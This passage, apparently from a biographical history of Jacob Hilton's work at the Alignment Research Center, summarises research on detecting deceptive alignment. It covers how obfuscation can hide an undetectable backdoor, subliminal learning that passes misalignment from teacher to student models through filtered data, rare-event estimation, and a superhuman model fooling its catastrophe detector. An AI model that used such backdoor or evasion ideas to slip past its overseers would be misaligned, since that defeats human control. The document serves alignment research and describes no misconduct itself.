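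The proof uses obfuscation to hide a backdoor. The original circuit computes a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key. To make the backdoored circuit, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, and writes in the wrong answer for the trigger. The attacker then obfuscates both circuits. Obfuscation rewrites circuits so that if any two behave identically, no fast algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

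A fast defender can do hardly better than chance at telling the original circuit from the backdoored one. The proof uses an intermediate circuit with the punctured key and the *correct* answer written in. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. Replacing the correct answer with the wrong one gives the backdoored circuit, and the defender can't detect that change either, because the punctured key gives no usable information about which answer is right.

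This is a problem for a method meant to work on any network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that construction, although it could produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. Christiano and colleagues suggested that access to the training process might make defense possible. In their construction, someone with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

Their most encouraging example is decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender just counts the questions on the suspicious input's path and flags the input if there are too many. Only about one input in a million follows any given path of 20 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one input in a thousand goes that deep. But a backdoor that changes very few answers needs a long path in either the original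 tree or the altered one.

This defence uses the way the tree computed its answer, and never runs the tree on any other input. The team called such defences mechanistic and preferred them to defences based on learning, since learning is what would have produced a deceptive model. A mechanistic defence is hard to find for anything like a neural network. Even for logical formulas, Thomas Read found a backdoor that triggers no unusual pattern at any individual gate, so checking the gates one at a time would miss it.

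The game's main weakness as a model of deceptive alignment is that a human attacker must work with a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a model that learned to deceive would respond to cues that suited its own circumstances. The theorems are therefore more useful for deciding which kinds of defence to look for than for judging whether real deception would be detectable.

### Estimating what never happens in tests

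The other main paper from this period, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tried one of ARC's ideas on real but very small language models. It was presented at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Wu and Hilton asked how often a model would produce a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) given random text of a certain kind. Random sampling works well for common outputs. But if an output appears once in a hundred million inputs, 65,000 samples will almost certainly contain no examples, so the estimate will be zero, just as it would if the true figure were one in a trillion.

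They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and random Spanish. For each combination they ran about 4.3 billion samples to find each token's true probability, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

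Two of the methods search for inputs that make the model produce the rare token. They sample from a distorted distribution in which such inputs are more common, then weight each result to correct for the distortion. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under the distorted distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, according to how much each possible token seems to push the model towards the rare token. The other changes the input one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that have this effect only together.

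The remaining two methods work even if the rare output never appears in the samples. The simpler one records how far the target's score falls below the winning score in each sample, and fits a bell curve to those gaps. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and applies the presumption of independence by treating them as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target.

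Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p using the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing dangers. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the penalty infinite, so they first fitted a correction curve to each method's output.

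The search methods performed best. The position-by-position version did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came third, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the project, later described this as a negative result for ARC's agenda, though not a conclusive one. His description is fair, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the existing approach on a test that ARC had designed.

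Wu and Hilton still had two reasons to pursue the losing approach, which estimates the probability of a failure from the model's internals. First, searching only works if someone can find an input that causes the failure, and sometimes that is infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. Second, training a model to lower an estimate based on search amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do. Training it to lower an estimate based on its internals could be a new way to make failures rarer.

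The experiment was much simpler than the failures that matter. Its inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and its "behaviours" were single tokens, which a developer could simply block. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, searching often finds no examples, so the estimate is zero. Treating uncorrelated parts as independent tends to overestimate the probability, because extreme values are common in the internal states of language models. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities.

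### Is the plan possible?

Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* included a diagram with heuristic explanations at the base, anomaly detection and rare-event estimates built on them, and alignment at the top. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had spent about three months at ARC that year, objected in the comments that the diagram relied too heavily on heuristic explanations. He thought independence assumptions were worth studying, but saw little evidence that they were the right foundation for explaining neural networks. He compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple computational rules.

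Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and conceded part of it. He thought independence was a reasonable best guess that ARC should not be committed to, and that ARC had spent too much effort on the detailed properties an estimator should have. But he was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations over ones that rely on human stories. He argued that advanced systems will have concepts people have no words for, and that interpretability had so far rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that practical performance was the wrong test for a young science, since by that standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone bred better crops. Vaintrob softened his view the following April in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, which he introduced as a "nuanced 'I was wrong' post".

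Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, went further in his criticism. He explained why he left in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first of three posts from spring 2025. By his account, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave it roughly zero.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what its training text contained, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation therefore has to include some patterns as unexplained facts. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as an unexplained fact, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi did not see how to allow the first kind of fact while excluding the second.

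A related problem is where to direct effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation could use up its effort working out that gravity accounts for both, and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

He also doubted the two applications. An anomaly detector would have to flag an AI faking the picture of the diamond but not an honest AI protecting the diamond with technology absent from its training, even though both are unusual. For rare events, he recalled an example of Christiano's in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Any distribution of test inputs people could write down would give those factors a negligible probability, so even a correct estimate of the danger would be too small to train against.

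ARC took the criticism well. It had supported Matolcsi in writing the posts, and it recommended them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the research rested on the more modest goal of developing a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would require dealing with facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem.

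In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC gave a longer reply. By then, ARC had stopped accepting some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, without explanation. It now aimed to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept as given only facts about the outside world that the training data reflect. It would also prefer to accept simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", over facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

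This draws a much clearer line than ARC had in 2025, but it makes the first step more ambitious, as acknowledged in the reply. Winer (2026) points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that Hilton's overview and Matolcsi's posts predate much of what ARC now considers central, including the matching sampling principle.

### Subliminal learning

Hilton's next paper with Owain Evans, his co-author on TruthfulQA, gave an example of something that inspecting a model's outputs can miss. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, including Hilton and Evans, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers remained, and trained a "student" on them. The student was a copy of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction about owls. Training on the numbers raised how often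 it named owls as its favourite animal from about 12% of the time to about 60%.

Misalignment spread in the same way. The team made a teacher misaligned by training it to write insecure code, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Students of normal teachers almost never gave such answers.

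The numbers probably did not contain a hidden message that any careful reader could learn to decode. A model that saw the numbers in its prompt, without being trained on them, did not pick up the trait, and the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

The team's theorem explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, towards some goal. The teacher's output on an input x changes by approximately g(x)·Δ, where g(x) is the output's sensitivity to each weight. Training the student to imitate the teacher on x moves the student's weights in the direction g(x), by an amount proportional to g(x)·Δ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is therefore proportional to the average of (g(x)·Δ)², which cannot be negative.

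So, to a first approximation, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Unless the overlap is zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at the teacher's goal. If the starting weights differ, g(x) differs too, and the argument no longer holds.

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes many, so it only partly explains the owl result. A small experiment with handwritten digits supports the idea. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to copy extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised more than half of the real digits in a test, provided it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

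*Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026. The findings matter in practice because developers now commonly train models on text written by other models. Filtering out bad content may not be enough if the model that wrote the text was misaligned and shares its origins with the one being trained.

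## Leading ARC and returning to research, mid-2025 to December 2026

Hilton ran ARC for much of this period while also doing research there. Christiano had left in 2024 to become head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. ARC does not seem to have announced when Hilton took over, but it was presumably around then. MATS listed him as executive director in December 2025, and ARC's team page still listed him as president and a board member in May 2026.

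ARC was small and worked much like a university research group. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of a two-week visit in late 2025, describes regular project meetings and arguments at the whiteboard over combinatorics problems. Job candidates usually spent ten weeks as visiting researchers first. The physicist had known ARC for its abstract approach and was astonished by how concrete the problems were, which was a fairly recent change.

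### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC narrowed its goal to predicting a network's behaviour more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of compute. This gave ARC a benchmark for new methods.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), a post Hilton co-authored, motivated the goal with a simple plan for alignment. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having several language models investigate each output together, then use adversarial training to make catastrophes less likely. One problem is that a model smarter than the detector might fool it. Another is that developers need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to reduce it, and sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. The new goal was aimed at the second problem.

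Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when an output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas about three million runs would give a rough estimate of the three separate chances. Neyman and colleagues expect the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than in this example. They think a full explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people.

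*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* points out that even a failure rate of one in a million is not good enough for a model that billions of people will use for years. Each sample could also take a lot of compute, since a group of other AI systems might have to examine the output.

This work is based on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any type of network and any desired accuracy, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a trained network, the estimator also gets an explanation of the structure from training. Neyman and colleagues expect to do much better than sampling on real networks, but they hope only to match it in the fully general case.

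ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can't infer from a network's success on 100 random inputs that it does well on average. The rule also applies to any part of the network, so the example with three conditions, which still samples each condition, is only partly mechanistic. The rule is so strict because ARC is worried about deceptive alignment.

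The intuition for the principle is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. One of its surprising consequences is that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the weaknesses of each network's strategy, although nobody knows how to do this.

### Networks with random weights

The best evidence for the principle so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), on which Hilton and Christiano were joint senior authors. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It takes in n numbers, where n is its width. Each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by an n-by-n table of weights and then, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero. The team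 studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. The problem is to find the average output of one particular network when its inputs follow a bell curve.

You need about 1/ε² runs to get an error of about ε by sampling. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total number of multiplications is of order n²/ε². For a network with four hidden layers and width 256, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs, or 3.3 billion multiplications.

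ARC's method starts from the inputs and works out how the numbers at each layer are distributed, without running the network. This is easy for a single neuron. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average after replacing negatives with zero is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Taking 10,000 samples would estimate this average with a typical error of 0.006.

Later layers are harder because the numbers entering them are correlated and no longer exactly follow a bell curve. The method describes their distribution using statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a simple way, but replacing negatives with zero doesn't, so the method approximates the result of that step and ignores most cumulants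 above a chosen order K. This works better in wide networks because each number entering a layer is a sum of contributions from many neurons, and such sums tend to be close to a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls like 1/n^K, while the number of operations in their fastest version grows like n^K once K is at least 3. With K = 3, reaching a squared error of about 1/n³ takes about n³ operations. Sampling would need n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ in total. The advantage is smaller when the desired accuracy falls between two values of K, because the method has to use the higher one. For the general case, the team proved that the method takes on the order of n/ε² operations, n times fewer than sampling. The proof requires ε to be no larger than about 1/n, and it covers networks whose layers apply polynomials instead of replacing negatives with zero.

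The method also had to correct for each neuron's correlation with itself. The approximation leaves out terms that are tiny for two different neurons in a wide network, because they are only weakly correlated, but a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself at any width, so the corresponding terms never become negligible. When the team removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

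In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that in some of the four-layer cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Running time was less favourable, because minor operations that the team had not optimised took up most of it.

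Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the normal variation in the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If they are right, going from two layers to eight makes the bound 256 times larger when K = 4. But large language models are not especially deep relative to their width. GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288, has a lower ratio of depth to width than a network with four layers of width 256, although its layers are more complicated. The training of real models is probably a bigger obstacle than their depth.

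The results were even better for rare events. The team changed the last hidden layer so that each neuron's output showed only whether its input exceeded a high threshold, and estimated how often this happened. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero. Unlike in ARC's earlier experiments on small language models, the method based on a network's internals performed best, although these networks were untrained.

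Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. They adjusted the small network's weights to reduce the estimated error, without running either network on any examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Hilton hopes such training could eventually prevent deceptive alignment. A mechanistic estimate could account for a disaster so rare that ordinary training may never encounter it.

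Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton used a similar technique in 1999 to calculate means and variances, and others later added covariances. ARC extended the method to cumulants of any order and worked out how large the errors are.

Later in May, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to problems outside neural networks, including random 3-SAT, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a particular value. A random assignment of values meets any one condition with probability 7/8. If the conditions were independent, it would meet every condition in a list of 20 about 7% of the time. But conditions that share variables are not independent, and tracking all their interactions soon becomes too complicated. The team's method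 adds one condition exactly, simplifies the description of the result, and then adds the next. The simplification is meant to keep the information that will matter most for the remaining conditions.

Hilton compared the work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to keep the estimates accurate as training changes those weights, which he expected to be much harder. As Winer describes the plan, ARC would monitor training, detect structure as it appears, and pass it to the estimator as advice. The method would also have to handle real-world inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which have no neat mathematical description. The random-network results provide little evidence about either problem, and they do not answer Matolcsi's objection that some of what a trained model has learned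 has no explanation in its weights.

### Christiano's return

By 22 July 2026, Christiano's website described him as ARC's executive director. He announced the change on 4 August in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), writing that Hilton was "remaining at ARC as VP of research". He explained why he had come back but gave no reason for the change in Hilton's role. In September, ARC's team page listed Hilton among the full-time researchers and no longer as an officer or board member. Christiano appeared in the same list, so the listing does not show that Hilton had given up the title of vice-president.

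Christiano saw ARC as the best single backup plan in case existing methods failed. He thought there was a 20–30% chance that they would fail before AI became broadly superhuman. ARC's plan relies on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation's behaviour has a good explanation. Christiano considered this very likely, noting that people have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity of this kind in mathematics and physics. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He put the chance of this below 50%.

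Overall, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, the low end of the 10–20% Matolcsi remembered hearing from colleagues. Christiano also thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which makes the gamble easier to justify.

On 9 September Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was still advising the US government, where he was to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to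 reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could help a lot if it did better. By November he was more worried, and told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%.

ARC's director was now helping oversee a company that Hilton had accused in March of tending to mislead people. ARC was also working with OpenAI on a mathematical problem.

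### A conjecture and its counterexample

The problem arose because "mechanistic" had no formal definition. AI systems are much better at searching for something when there is a precise test for it. ARC therefore looked for a formal property that could stand in for being mechanistic, and thought it might have found one in a slightly stronger version of the matching sampling principle.

The squared error of random sampling falls like 1/N after N samples. The sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches about 14.4 after a million terms and grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always keeps the corresponding sum finite. Such an estimate would have to be only slightly better than sampling. For example, if its squared error fell like 1/(N(ln N)²), the sum from N = 2 onwards would stay below 2.2. Researchers could then have asked an AI system to look for any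 estimator with a finite sum, hoping it would turn out to be mechanistic.

After about six months of work, ARC was about to release a paper on the conjecture when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced this on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They had verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They thanked two people at OpenAI for their help, including Gabriel Wu, Hilton's co-author on the paper about rare outputs.

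The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture about how often an algorithm looks up data, not how long it computes. ARC may need to assume that certain problems are computationally hard to extend the counterexample to the main conjecture, so Hilton and colleagues say only that the main conjecture is "very likely false". They are confident that the counterexample reveals a real obstacle rather than a flaw in the conjecture's wording. They have not written it up properly and have published only a short summary by GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's public models.

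Several positive results still stand. ARC has mechanistic estimators with a finite total for random formulas like those in 3-SAT, for certain products of random tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), and for the covariances produced by a chain of linear operations. The covariance estimator works even in the worst case. The matching sampling principle also still stands, because it only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues became slightly less confident in the principle and much less hopeful about finding a simple formal substitute.

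The proposed test could also be passed by methods that are not mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat random sampling by enough to keep the total finite, but they still work by running the computation and observing the results. A finite total would have been a useful hint for an AI system, and ARC still sometimes uses it as one, but people would still have had to judge what counts as mechanistic.

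The project took ARC's researchers and visitors about a person-year of work, a lot for an organisation with five full-time researchers. Hilton and colleagues call it "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", meaning they should have known better at the time. Their main reason is that they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

The word "predictably" in their note links to *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton's page of short posts on LessWrong. He had written there that AI could plausibly become vastly superhuman at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s, even while it remained worse than people at most white-collar jobs. About a year later he wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated the pace of progress. So the criticism seems fair, at least of Hilton, since he had made the forecast himself. But somebody other than the OpenAI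 model had to come up with the conjecture and see why it would be useful.

ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. In August Christiano had already advertised for an "automation lead" to automate ARC's work as quickly as possible.
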